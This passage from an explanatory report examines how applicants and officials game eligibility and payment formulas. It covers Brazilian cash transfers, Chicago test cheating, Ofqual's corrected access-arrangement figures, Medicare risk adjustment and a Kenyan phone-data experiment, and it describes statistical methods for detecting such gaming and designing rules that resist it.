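The method can fail altogether when people report round numbers. Brazil's cash transfer programme Bolsa Família bases eligibility on the income households report. *Welfare Analysis of Changing Notches* (Bergstrom, Dodds and Rios, 2023) found that these incomes clustered heavily at multiples of 50 reais, less heavily at multiples of 10, and also at cut-offs the government had abandoned years earlier. No smooth curve could describe what the distribution would have looked like without the current cut-off.

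Bergstrom and colleagues used a change in Brazil's benefit rules. Until June 2014, a single adult without children received 70 reais a month if she reported an income of 70 reais or less. The government then raised both the benefit and the cut-off to 77. Incomes well below 70 qualified before and after, so the change gave nobody a new reason to report them. The researchers measured how the number of households reporting incomes of 70 and above had moved with the numbers reporting these lower incomes before the change, and used that relationship to predict what would have happened without it. About 49,000 more households than predicted reported an income at the new cut-off, and 27,000 fewer reported one at the old cut-off. The researchers infer that 27,000 households raised their reported income from the old cut-off to the new one and another 22,000 lowered theirs to the new one.

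Rounding cannot easily explain why so many people suddenly had an income of 77 reais. But the estimate depends on the earlier relationship continuing, which Bergstrom and colleagues checked with placebo tests. It also covers only single adults without children, who made up 6.3% of the programme's beneficiaries.

### Gaming without a spike, and spikes without gaming

Scores can be smoothly distributed even when people are dishonest. Suppose every household in the invented example made itself look three points poorer. Each score would then be recorded for as many households as naturally belonged three points higher, so 530 households would appear at 50 and 540 at 51. Neither the density tests nor the excess count would detect this. Yet all 1,560 households with natural scores of 51 to 53 would get the benefit, about eight times as many as the 190 that moved in the table.

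This kind of gaming is likely when people know which answers make them look poor but don't know the cut-off. It is also likely when each extra point raises the payment a little. A Medicare insurer, for example, gains from another diagnosis whether the member's risk score is low or high, so it has no particular score to aim for.

A spike at a cut-off can arise without gaming. Pupils may bunch just above a pass mark because they studied until they could pass, and English hospitals moved many patients out of emergency departments just before the four-hour limit by treating them faster. When people round their incomes, a spike will appear at any cut-off set at a round number.

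A spike can even be a sign that the right people are getting help. If a council publicises an income limit, households just above it may not apply, so the number of applicants can drop sharply at the limit even when everyone tells the truth. Appeals that correct mistaken scores, as some in Georgia probably did, also enlarge the spike.

An analyst can rule out some of these explanations by checking whether the spike moves when the cut-off does. A spike caused by rounding or old habits should stay where it was, but one caused by the rule should move with the cut-off, as it did in Brazil, in Vietnam and under the window tax. Even then, the analyst cannot tell from the spike alone whether people lied or changed their behaviour. In the simple model that Bergstrom and colleagues use, everyone who lies to qualify reports exactly the cut-off, but people who worked less to stay eligible would also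 stop there.

The size of a spike in reported incomes is a poor guide to how much harm the misreporting does. Despite the bunching, Bergstrom and colleagues estimate that Brazilian households valued the 2014 change at between 0.90 and 1.12 reais for each real it cost the government. Households that understated their income to qualify were typically in the poorer half of the population, so much of the money still went to people with modest incomes.

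### Comparing records with other evidence

Where gaming leaves no spike, an analyst can compare the programme's records with a survey that has no bearing on benefits. Both should ask similar people the same questions at about the same time. If 35% of households in the survey own a refrigerator but only 20% of those in the benefit records do, applicants may be hiding refrigerators, or they may simply be poorer, since poor families are more likely to apply. A fairer comparison would match households on traits that are hard to hide, such as the number of rooms. Better still, the analyst could link the two sets of records and compare what the same family said in each.

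This comparison can reveal gaming at every score, not only near a cut-off. But it fails if people also misreport in the survey, as Indonesian families did about their televisions. An analyst who compared that survey with the poverty census would have found that they agreed and wrongly concluded that both were accurate.

Recalculating scores is a narrower test. The analyst applies the official formula to each household's stored answers and compares the result with the recorded score. Any difference means that someone changed the score directly or that the program made an error. The test can't detect changes to the answers themselves, which is how Colombian officials had lowered most scores. A log of every edit would show answers that someone altered after the interview, but not false answers that an official entered from the start.

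### Searching for improbable answers

It is hard to invent or alter many records and still make the answers look as though different people gave them. Jacob and Levitt used this difficulty to look for cheating in Chicago. In every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 (about ages 8 to 14) gave on a standardised test between 1993 and 2000, they looked for two signs that a teacher or administrator had raised a class's marks.

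One sign was a large rise in scores that did not last. Pupils who have really learned something should keep some of the gain, but a gain from cheating should disappear the next year unless the next teacher cheats too. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its average gain this year, and again by the same pupils' gain next year, and combined the ranks:

score swing = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

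A class at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might be at 0.95 and then 0.60, which gives only 1.06. Squaring gives more weight to extreme changes.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt predicted how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's background and scores in other years. They then measured four things in each class:

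- how improbable its most unusual block of identical answers to consecutive questions was;
- how closely pupils' answers agreed across the whole test;
- whether that agreement was much stronger on some questions than on others;
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total score.

It is suspicious when fifteen pupils in a weak class all give the same correct answers to the last five questions on a test. It is not suspicious when ten bright pupils all get the first five right, because the early questions are usually easy. If each of the fifteen pupils had a 30% chance of answering each of the last five questions correctly, and the answers were independent, the probability of them all doing so would be 0.3 to the power of 75, or about 1 in 10³⁹. The answers are not independent, since the pupils share a teacher who may have stressed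 certain topics, so Jacob and Levitt used such probabilities only to rank classes against each other.

An honest class could have strange answers or a large score swing, so the estimate relies on how often the two appear together. Across most classes, those with stranger answers were no more likely to have a large swing, but the share with large swings rose sharply among the classes with the strangest answers. Suppose that 5% of ordinary classes have a large swing. Without cheating, about ten of the 200 classes with the strangest answers would be expected to have one. If 60 do, cheating probably accounts for the other 50.

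Jacob and Levitt used this reasoning to estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classes each year. The method found little cheating when they randomly assigned pupils to imaginary classes, so the result is not an artifact of the calculation. The pattern also fits the incentives. After Chicago made the test more important in 1996, suspected cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. It was less common in mixed-grade classes, where a cheating teacher would have had to deal with two different exams.

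The method is best at detecting crude cheating. When Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering answer sheets themselves, it missed many moderate cases. A teacher could avoid detection by changing a few different answers for each pupil, and one who only allowed extra time would leave no unusual pattern. The method also doesn't show whether a teacher changed the sheets afterwards, gave out answers during the test or taught the questions in advance.

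In spring 2002 Chicago's schools chief, Arne Duncan, invited Jacob and Levitt to try their method of detecting cheating on new test results. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how they chose about 120 classes to take a different version of the test three or four weeks later, supervised by specially trained staff. They did not yet have the next year's scores, so they relied on the current gains and the answer patterns. They included suspected classes, classes with large gains but ordinary answers, and a random group for comparison.

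The suspected classes' scores fell sharply on the retest, while the other classes kept almost all of their gains. This is strong evidence that the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching. Checking answers as well as results was valuable because a search based on large gains alone would have cast suspicion on some of the city's best teachers. The district opened investigations into 29 classes. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, later reported that six teachers had lost their jobs and three principals had received reprimands.

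The retest also included four classes that anonymous informants had accused of cheating. Jacob and Levitt had not found any of these classes suspicious enough to select as likely cheaters. Tips may therefore identify cheating that a statistical search misses, or they may be false accusations by colleagues who dislike the teacher.

### Re-inspecting at random

Until a few years before the experiment, Chicago had mostly chosen about 100 classes a year at random for retesting. This was an inefficient way to catch cheats. Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 classes cheated each year. If those were 5% of all classes, a random sample of 100 would include about five of them.

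Random inspection measures how common gaming is better than a search for suspicious records does, because the sample represents everyone and inspectors don't have to guess how people cheat. The estimate is rough when the sample is small. If inspectors find five cases in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Searching for suspicious records can find more offenders for the same money, but inspectors can't tell from the results how many they missed.

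Inspectors also have to separate gaming from ordinary error. Suppose they revisit 200 randomly chosen applicants for a cash benefit and find that 30 have a higher income than they stated and 12 a lower one. If honest mistakes go both ways equally often, about 12 of the 30 made honest mistakes, which suggests that the other 18, or about 9% of applicants, understated their income deliberately. The sample should include refused applicants, because a programme that selects people with low recorded incomes will also select some whose incomes it underestimated by chance. A second visit to recipients alone would therefore tend to find higher incomes even if nobody had lied. A family's income may also have changed between the two visits.

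Inspections will not expose gaming in which people actually change their behavior, as the Texas students did by choosing weaker schools, because the records are accurate. Evidence of that kind of gaming comes from later outcomes, such as the death rates of balloon-pump patients.

### When the count itself is wrong

The way figures are compiled may also produce a suspicious trend. In England, pupils with disabilities or injuries can have extra time, a reader or other help in GCSE exams, usually taken at 16, and A levels, usually taken at 18. A school could try to raise its results by requesting extra time for pupils who don't need it.

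Official figures seemed to support this suspicion. Chantler-Hicks reports in *Ofqual probe finds exam extra time figures wrong for years* that the number of these arrangements rose by 12.3% in 2023–24, to about 625,000. Almost 42% of private school pupils apparently had extra time, compared with 26.5% in state secondary schools. The education secretary called the gap "a real concern" and asked the exam regulator, Ofqual, to investigate.

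In July 2025 Ofqual withdrew its statistics on exam access arrangements for 2014 to 2024, because they greatly overstated how many students had help. Ofqual's *Shedding new light on access arrangements data* (2025) explains that the figures included students with a valid approval who took no exams that year, and counted some students more than once. Nobody had linked the approvals to records of who was sitting exams. An industry source told Chantler-Hicks that exam boards keep each approval on their systems for about two years so that students don't have to reapply.

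Chantler-Hicks reports that, in the withdrawn data, about three in ten pupils received extra time in 2023–24. Ofqual's *Access arrangements for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives a corrected share of between 14.7% and 20.6%. Ofqual gives a range because it still can't match every approval to a student.

Even after the correction, the estimated share of students with any arrangement rose from between 7.9% and 14.6% in 2016–17 to between 15.9% and 22.5% in 2023–24. A gap between schools also remained. In 2024–25, an estimated 22.4% to 32.1% of students in independent schools and colleges had extra time, compared with 14.6% to 22.0% in state secondaries. In November 2026, Tes' *The growing gap between private and state students on exam time* reported that the gap had widened in newer data.

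The remaining rise could reflect gaming or better recognition of disabilities, and private schools may have more staff to identify pupils who need help. Ofqual found no evidence of misuse, but it was checking how it had counted approvals, not whether each student needed one. It also notes that the share of students with extra time is broadly in line with the share of pupils who have special educational needs. But schools identify most of those pupils, so the two figures are not independent.

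### Which method suits which kind of gaming

An analyst who suspects gaming should first check whether each row in the data stands for a person, an application or an approval. The choice of method then depends on how people are likely to be gaming the rule.

| Kind of gaming | Suitable method | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a score just past a known cut-off | Density test, then an excess count | Rounding, honest effort, appeals, people who don't apply |
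| Hiding income or possessions at any score | Survey with nothing at stake, or random re-inspection | People who also hide things from the survey, or whose circumstances have changed |
| Entering a false total score | Recalculation from the stored answers | False answers that produce the desired score |
| Inventing or altering many records | Search for improbable patterns | Carefully varied answers |
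| Changing real circumstances or treatment | Comparison of behaviour and outcomes before and after the rule | Other changes at the same time |

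## Choosing and weighting the criteria

Dropping a proxy that people are gaming works well if another proxy carries the same information and is harder to alter, but often there is no such proxy. A council that dropped every gamed proxy for its heating grants would lose the doctor's letter and the stated income, and would have to allocate the grants by floor area alone.

People can alter most proxies, but doing so takes effort or money. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) points out that designers who drop the gameable proxies are in effect assuming that people can alter those without limit and the remaining ones not at all. A designer can instead keep a gameable proxy but give it less weight, so that people have less reason to alter it.

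### Weights that allow for the response

A statistician who fits an ordinary payment formula chooses the flat sum a and the payment per point b that make this quantity as small as possible:

average of (y − a − b·x)²

Here y is the amount the service would ideally pay an applicant, and x is her natural score. But the best-response model predicts that she will add b/c points once the formula is in force, where c reflects her manipulation cost. To find a strategy-robust rule, the statistician puts that response into the calculation and minimises

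average of (y − a − b·(x + b/c))²

He doesn't need to know each applicant's c, only how it varies across the population.

Take the earlier example in which natural scores equal need exactly and half the applicants can game. At a payment of 1 per point they add two points, so at a payment of b they add 2b points and collect an extra 2b². If the service sets the flat sum so that the average payment is right, the gamers receive b² too much and everyone else b² too little. The mean squared error is then

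(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in need, and the second is the error from gaming. A regression on old records would set b at 1, because that value fits the records perfectly. Once the score was in use, the error would be 1, the same as if the service ignored the score and paid everyone the same amount. The error is smallest, at 0.29, when b is about 0.59.

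Shrinking the weight helps here because the payment rises with the score. If a service gives a fixed benefit to everyone past a cut-off, halving all the weights and the cut-off changes nothing, since applicants need the same changes as before to qualify. The designer of such a rule can improve it only by moving weight from proxies that are easy to alter to ones that are hard to alter.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a formula with three proxies. The best predictor was also the easiest to alter, and half the people could alter all three proxies ten times as easily as the other half. Ordinary regression gave the best predictor a weight of 3.01 and the others 0.10 each. Its mean squared error was 0.25 on the old data and about 4,200 once people responded to the formula. A strategy-robust rule, which takes such responses into account, cut the weight on the best predictor to 0.29 and raised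 the weight on the second proxy to 0.50. Its error was 6.9 once people responded. Paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about 10, so the rule avoided the very large error of ordinary regression but recovered only a modest part of the original information.

An easily gamed proxy can still warrant a high weight if the people who should receive more also find gaming easier. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate this case in the online appendix to the same paper. The strategy-robust weight on the easily gamed proxy was 1.88, close to the 1.96 that ordinary regression gave it. When the people who should receive more found gaming harder, the strategy-robust weight dropped to 0.31, while the ordinary regression weight stayed at 1.96.

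### The field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method in 2019 and early 2020 with 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. They modelled the experiment on digital lending, in which companies analyse applicants' phone use to decide how much to lend. Borrowers were already gaming such formulas. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day.

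Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. In some weeks they received the same payment however they used their phones, which showed how they normally behaved. In other weeks the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few offers were penalties instead. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to them and calculate a manipulation cost for each behaviour.

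Texts were the easiest to alter. According to the estimates, a reward of one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, whereas one cent per outgoing call would add only about two calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures such as the day-to-day variation in texts were harder to change than simple counts. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could alter their behaviour about twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

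In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that a participant had a certain trait, such as a high income. Chance decided whether the guess came from an ordinary or a strategy-robust formula, and whether the participant could see the formula. The ordinary formulas came from LASSO, a common form of regression that penalises large weights and drops proxies that add little to the prediction. LASSO takes no account of how easily people can alter a proxy. Every formula used at most three behaviours, so that people could read it on a small screen. These were the two for income:

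| Behaviour | Manipulation cost (c) | Ordinary weight (cents) | Strategy-robust weight (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The strategy-robust formula kept most of the weight on calls but only about a quarter of the weight on texts sent.

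Participants who saw a formula usually responded to it. Across all the traits, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 39% among participants who knew only which trait the app was looking for. Many of these individual estimates were imprecise. The researchers then compared what each formula paid with what it should have paid, given the participant's actual trait:

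| Formula | Typical error when secret | Typical error when disclosed | Disclosed error compared with the secret ordinary formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (LASSO) | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% higher |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 9.3% higher |

Switching to strategy-robust formulas reduced the accuracy lost through disclosure by 59% (standard error 19 percentage points). Among disclosed formulas, the strategy-robust ones had 11% less error, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

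The method was better at avoiding bad formulas than at predicting their error. The model predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary formulas' error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For the strategy-robust formulas, it predicted an error of $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13.

The experiment is a weaker guide to public services than these figures suggest. Payments under disclosed formulas averaged less than $4 a week, and each challenge lasted only a week. Families in a cash aid programme may have far more to gain and several years to learn from their neighbours. The app also recorded phone use directly, so participants had to send texts or make calls to change their scores, whereas an applicant for cash aid can often just give a false answer.

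Phone records were also poor predictors even without gaming. They explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so they reduced the typical error by little more than 1% compared with guessing the average. Björkegren and colleagues also favoured traits for which the two kinds of formula differed substantially, which probably made the strategy-robust formulas' advantage larger than it would be for a typical trait.

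A ministry would find it hard to measure manipulation costs in the same way, because it would have to pay randomly chosen families to do things like sell their cows. It could instead ask people to estimate the costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, how much Kenyans would change their phone use for a given reward. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in simulations, a formula based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, though none for intelligence. Rough estimates may be enough for a designer to avoid the most vulnerable formulas.

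### Dropping and shrinking together

The same appendix compares the strategy-robust formulas with the usual advice to drop easily gamed proxies. For income, excluding the half of the behaviours that were easiest to alter lowered the simulated error of a disclosed formula from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the strategy-robust formula's $3.59. For intelligence, excluding them raised the error very slightly, because the formula lost useful information. Dropping easily gamed proxies can therefore help, but a designer needs to know more than how easily people can alter each proxy to tell when it will.

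Kaur and colleagues examine what else the designer needs to know in the case of a formula like the one Medicare uses to pay insurers. Agencies rarely rebuild such formulas from scratch, because they have to defend large changes during public rule-making. Kaur and colleagues therefore allow the agency only to drop diagnoses and to shrink the remaining weights by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. One setting controls the penalty for the whole formula, so the agency can't penalize the most easily gamed diagnoses more heavily.

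Dropping a diagnosis reduces gaming but loses any information the remaining diagnoses don't supply. It also changes how well the single penalty works, because one penalty level suits all the remaining diagnoses only if they are about equally easy to game. If some are much easier to game than others, any level will be too weak for some or too strong for others. An agency may therefore do best to keep a group of easily gamed diagnoses and shrink their weights, provided they predict costs well and are about equally easy for insurers to game. It has more reason to drop a diagnosis if another one provides much the same information and is harder to game.

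The best choice of diagnoses also depends on the penalty, so the agency has to choose the two together. In one of Kaur and colleagues' examples, a proxy predicts the outcome well, but nobody knows exactly how easy it is to game. A second proxy, which is harder to game, has a correlation of 0.98 with the first. In the worst case, keeping both proxies and shrinking their weights adds 0.24 to the unavoidable error. Dropping the first proxy without shrinking the second's weight adds 0.27, while dropping the first and shrinking the second's weight adds only 0.17.

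These results depend on leaving the constant in the formula unchanged, which an agency might not have to do. In Kaur and colleagues' model, every insurer games equally, so gaming raises all predictions by the same amount. Medicare could then remove the entire error by lowering the constant, as Hennessy and Goodhart showed. Kaur and colleagues reply that the right correction depends on manipulation costs, which the agency can only estimate. In the example with two proxies, correcting the constant by a best guess could add as much as 1 to the error. That is a fair defence of shrinking, but a more important problem with relying on the constant is that insurers differ greatly in how many diagnoses they record, which the model leaves out.

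Kaur and colleagues also applied their method to Medicare's current formula, using 5,000 simulated patients. They based the patients on a survey of self-reported health, in which nobody had a financial reason to add conditions, and then added diagnoses to match the differences between private plans and traditional Medicare. Only 30 of the formula's 115 conditions occurred among these patients.

They compared their method with a proposal, which Kronick and colleagues examined in 2025, to drop the ten diagnosis groups that contribute most to the extra coding in private plans. Six of those groups occurred in the simulated data. After gaming, a formula that kept 25 of the 30 conditions, including all six groups, had an error about 40% lower than a formula that shrank the weights without dropping any conditions. It also did better than a formula that dropped all six groups.

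The 40% is not a forecast of how much money Medicare would save. Kaur and colleagues generated the patients' costs from Medicare's published weights and constructed the scores for how easy each diagnosis was to game. They also used the same model of insurers' behaviour to choose the formulas and to judge them. The exercise is a good reason not to drop diagnoses automatically, but real insurers might behave quite differently from the model.

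### What Medicare removed and constrained

Medicare's designers have a written principle in favour of dropping. It calls for excluding diagnoses that are "particularly subject to intentional or unintentional discretionary coding variation", according to McDermott's *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement*, a law firm's summary. It also excludes diagnoses that are not credible predictors of cost. In the formula that Medicare began to phase in in 2024, CMS removed three categories:

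- protein-calorie malnutrition;
- angina pectoris, a chest pain that occurs when the heart gets too little blood;
- one form of narrowed arteries in the limbs, which causes pain during exercise.

CMS kept diabetes and congestive heart failure in the formula but gave all three levels of diabetes the same weight, and did likewise for three categories of heart failure. Suppose an insurer had received $1,000 a year for a member with mild diabetes and $3,000 for one with complications. It could gain $2,000 by recording complications. If it receives $2,000 for either, it gains nothing by exaggerating a member's diabetes, but it gains twice as much as before by recording mild diabetes in a member without a diagnosis. It also receives $1,000 less for a member who really has complications. Equal weights therefore suit conditions that are easier for insurers to exaggerate than to invent.

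The formula did not become simpler overall. McDermott reports that the number of payment categories rose from 86 to 115, mainly because CMS moved to a newer system of diagnosis codes, while the number of codes that count towards payment fell from 9,797 to 7,770. In its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2024 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2023), CMS gave the new formula a third of the weight in 2024 and planned to raise this to two-thirds in 2025 and the full weight in 2026.

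The American College of Cardiology told CMS that it was concerned about unintended consequences for several conditions, including diabetes, heart failure and angina (ACC, *CMS Finalizes 2024 Medicare Advantage Rates and Policies*, 2023). For example, an insurer that is paid nothing extra for malnourished members could have a reason to avoid enrolling them. Whether it would lose money on them depends on how much of their cost is predicted by the other diagnoses in their records. Kaur and colleagues say an agency should check this before dropping a criterion.

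Their case study bears on whether CMS should go further and drop conditions such as diabetes. It does not settle whether CMS was right to remove these three categories, because it starts from the new formula, which already excludes them. MedPAC's projections suggest that the new formula has substantially reduced excess risk scores, but lower scores alone do not show that payments now match the cost of each member's care more closely.

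### Longer lists of criteria

Designers can also protect a rule by adding criteria, so that no single proxy matters much. In the best-response model, a proxy inflates payments by its squared weight divided by its manipulation cost. A proxy with a weight of 1 and a cost of 2 inflates them by 1/2. If the designer splits that weight equally between two proxies with the same manipulation cost, applicants spread their efforts across both and gain half as much. Each proxy inflates payments by 1/8, for a total of 1/4.

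*Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) shows that using more indicators of poverty in a proxy means test can make targeting worse when a corruptible official carries out the test. This can happen even if the extra indicators make the formula statistically more accurate, because the longer rule may be harder to enforce.

Adding criteria can make a rule more accurate but still lead to fewer correct decisions if officials follow it less often, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a rule with one criterion classifies 80% of households correctly and a rule with ten criteria classifies 90% correctly. An official follows the short rule in 95% of cases because neighbours can easily see when he breaks it, but he follows the long rule in only 60% because few people can check it. If he is right half the time when he doesn't follow the rule, the short rule leads to correct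 decisions for 78.5% of households and the long rule for only 74%.

In *Targeting with Agents*, Niehaus and colleagues collected data on rule-breaking and bribes to test whether the conditions for this trade-off existed in India, where poor households are supposed to receive Below Poverty Line cards. Less eligible households paid larger bribes and were less likely to hold a card, so the official criteria had some influence, but the paper describes both effects as weak and violations as widespread. This is good evidence that officials did not apply the criteria faithfully. It does not show that a shorter list would have worked better, because the researchers did not compare a short list with a long one in practice.

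The right number of criteria therefore depends partly on who can alter the record. Adding criteria may help if applicants exaggerate one or two answers. It would have done little to stop the Colombian officials who entered whole sets of false answers, and it would have given inspectors more to verify.

### Updating the weights from gamed records

An agency could avoid predicting people's responses by re-estimating its formula every year or so from the latest records, which statisticians call retraining. This reduces the weight on a proxy that has become less informative, but each new formula changes people's incentives again. The table shows retraining in the earlier example, starting with the ordinary weight of 1 and assuming that the agency can observe everyone's true need in each round.

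| Round | Weight in force | Points added by those who can game | Mean squared error in use | Weight that best fits the new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

After the first round, the agency cuts the weight because the scores have become less informative. People then game less, the new records look more reliable, and the agency raises the weight again. The weight comes close to the strategy-robust value of 0.59 in the fourth round but eventually settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. If an agency had started at 0.59, ordinary retraining on the new records would have moved the weight to 0.74, undoing the strategy-robust rule.

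Retraining can work much worse than this. In the simulation with three proxies, Björkegren and colleagues found that the formula swung between high and low weights on the proxy that was easiest to manipulate. Its error in use moved between about 4,200 and 1,500, and the formula had not settled after 1,000 rounds. When they pooled the records from all previous rounds, it settled with an error of 7.2, close to the strategy-robust rule's 6.9. When they simulated retraining with the manipulation costs they had measured in Kenya, the formulas came close to the strategy-robust ones after about four rounds and then got worse. For formulas that predicted intelligence, retraining eventually gave worse results than keeping the original formula.

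Agencies rarely observe the true criterion for everyone, so a ministry that updates a poverty score needs a survey that measures household spending and possessions accurately. If families also hide televisions from the survey, as they did in Indonesia, the ministry will estimate the new weights from false answers.

Medicare has a better source of data for estimating its weights than most programs do, because the records of traditional Medicare exclude the extra diagnoses that private insurers report. For the 2024 formula, CMS replaced diagnoses from 2014 and spending from 2015 with diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. But insurers still respond to the weights once CMS publishes them, so newer records alone cannot prevent overpayment.

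## Cut-offs, documents, audits and secrecy

Shrinking the weights in a formula helps a service whose benefits increase with each point, but not one that gives the same benefit to everyone past a cut-off. A service with a cut-off can raise it instead.

### Raising the cut-off

Suppose a council gives £300 to every household that scores 50 or more for need, and raising a score by m points costs a household 12·m² pounds in effort and risk. Five points cost 12 × 25 = £300, so a household up to five points short can afford to make up the difference, and one further away can't. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, calls this distance the manipulation buffer. If the benefit is worth V and the manipulation cost is (c/2)·m², as in the best-response model, the buffer is the value of m at which the cost equals V:

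buffer = √(2V/c)

A benefit worth four times as much doubles the buffer. Because people within the buffer move up, the announced cut-off works like a lower one:

effective cut-off = announced cut-off − buffer

A council that wants to help households who would score 50 or more without gaming should announce a cut-off of 55. Households at 50 to 54 will raise their scores to 55, but those below 50 won't find it worthwhile.

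A single correction works only if everyone can game equally easily. Bong considers a programme that helps some people and harms others, such as a subsidised scheme for building a credit record. The score is a person's predicted gain from the programme, so the ideal cut-off is zero. One group has a buffer of 0.90 and another, which finds gaming harder, has a buffer of 0.35. An announced cut-off of 0.90 keeps out everyone the programme would harm. But the second group then faces an effective cut-off of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so members who would gain less than that miss out. Announcing 0.625, halfway between the two buffers, makes the effective cut-off 0.275 too low for the first group and 0.275 too high for the second.

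Bong also simulated a population of three groups, in which 60% of people had a buffer of 0.90, 25% had a buffer of 0.70 and 15% had a buffer of 0.35. The gains and losses are averages per person, in the units of the score.

| Announced cut-off | Aim | Gain achieved | Loss from admitting people it harms | Loss from refusing people it helps | Loss in the worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
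| 0 | None (ignores gaming) | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| 0.625 | Limit the loss in any one group | 0.277 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| 0.773 | Largest total gain | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| 0.901 | Admit nobody it harms | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| One for each group | Correct each buffer separately | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Setting a cut-off without accounting for gaming loses almost half of the possible gain. The three cut-offs that account for gaming and apply equally to all groups achieve similar totals, but the safest places nearly three times as much burden on the worst-affected group as the most even-handed does. Separate cut-offs for each group perform best, though the law may forbid them, and they work only if people can't switch groups. Honest members of a group that can game easily would also face the highest cut-off.

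The correction assumes that everyone who could profit from gaming will do it, but in Georgia only about 30% of families just over the line for a higher payment asked for a new interview. If the council announces a cut-off of 55, an honest household at 52 gets nothing, although the council meant to help it. Bong's measure of gain also leaves out what applicants spend to reach the cut-off.

A council could estimate the buffer by watching which households reach a known cut-off and which fall short. Bong warns that the estimate holds only for the score people were responding to, and that there may be no single buffer that fits if people value the benefit differently.

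### A gradual chance instead of a step

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, look for rules under which nobody gains by altering a score. Their rules give each score a chance of receiving the benefit, and for any two scores s and t the chances must satisfy

chance at t − chance at s ≤ cost of moving from s to t

where the cost is a fraction of what the benefit is worth. An ordinary cut-off breaks this condition, because the chance jumps from 0 to 1 over a single point that costs much less than the benefit.

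Suppose a grant is worth £1,000, each point costs just over £100 to fake, and 100 people have each score before any faking. The council wants to help those with 50 or more. It can let the chance of a grant rise by 10 percentage points with each point, from zero at 45 to certainty at 55, without making faking worthwhile, because a point costs more than a tenth of the grant to fake. Someone at 47 has a 20% chance. Faking a score of 50 would raise it to 50%, which is worth £300 to her but costs slightly more. The table compares this rule with two cut-offs, assuming that everyone who can profit from gaming does so.

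| Rule | People wrongly given the grant | People wrongly refused | Spent on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 50 | 900 | 0 | about £450,000 |
| Cut-off at 59 | 0 | 0 | about £450,000 |
| Chance rising from 45 to 55 | 100 | 150 | £0 |

The cut-off at 59 selects exactly the right people, but 900 of them have to fake their scores to get what the council intended to give them. The gradual rule results in 250 mistakes, but it gives nobody a reason to cheat, and honest people don't lose their place for not faking their scores.

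When the benefit is cash, a council could pay 20% of the grant instead of offering a 20% chance of the full amount. That would give people much the same incentives and avoid a lottery, which administrators dislike. It wouldn't work for a kidney or a school place, which can't be divided.

The people who find gaming easiest determine how gradual the rule must be for everyone. If a few could fake a point for just over £50, the chance would have to rise half as fast, from zero at a score of 40 to 100% at 60, and mistakes would double to 500. A person at 45 would then have a 25% chance instead of none, and a person at 55 would have a 75% chance instead of certainty. In an earlier version of the paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2025) find more generally that when gaming is fairly hard, the presence of the best gamers helps people with low scores and hurts people with high ones.

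The rule also works only if there is some deterrent to even a tiny lie. In the best-response model the deterrent is (c/2)·m², which is almost zero for small lies. With such a weak deterrent, if scores can vary by tiny amounts, the only falsification-proof rule is to give everyone the same chance. This seriously limits services that rely on what people say about themselves, unless they can deter small lies.

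Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when faking is hard to start but each further point is easier to fake than the last, the best falsification-proof rule is often S-shaped, with an applicant's chance of being accepted rising fastest around the score at which people should start to qualify. In such cases, a designer who cared only about selecting the right people would do better to let some falsification happen and allow for it. But applicants at every score are better off under the falsification-proof rule, and the loss in accuracy can be very small. The case for the rule is stronger when the designer also cares about applicants' welfare or wider harms such as lost trust, when falsifying is hard, and when the score is only loosely related to the true criterion.

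### What documents can prove

Asking for documents can make lying harder, as it did for pupils with false addresses in Copenhagen. In *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, Huang and Lee (2026) work out which priorities can be supported by documents if applicants can't forge them but can leave some out.

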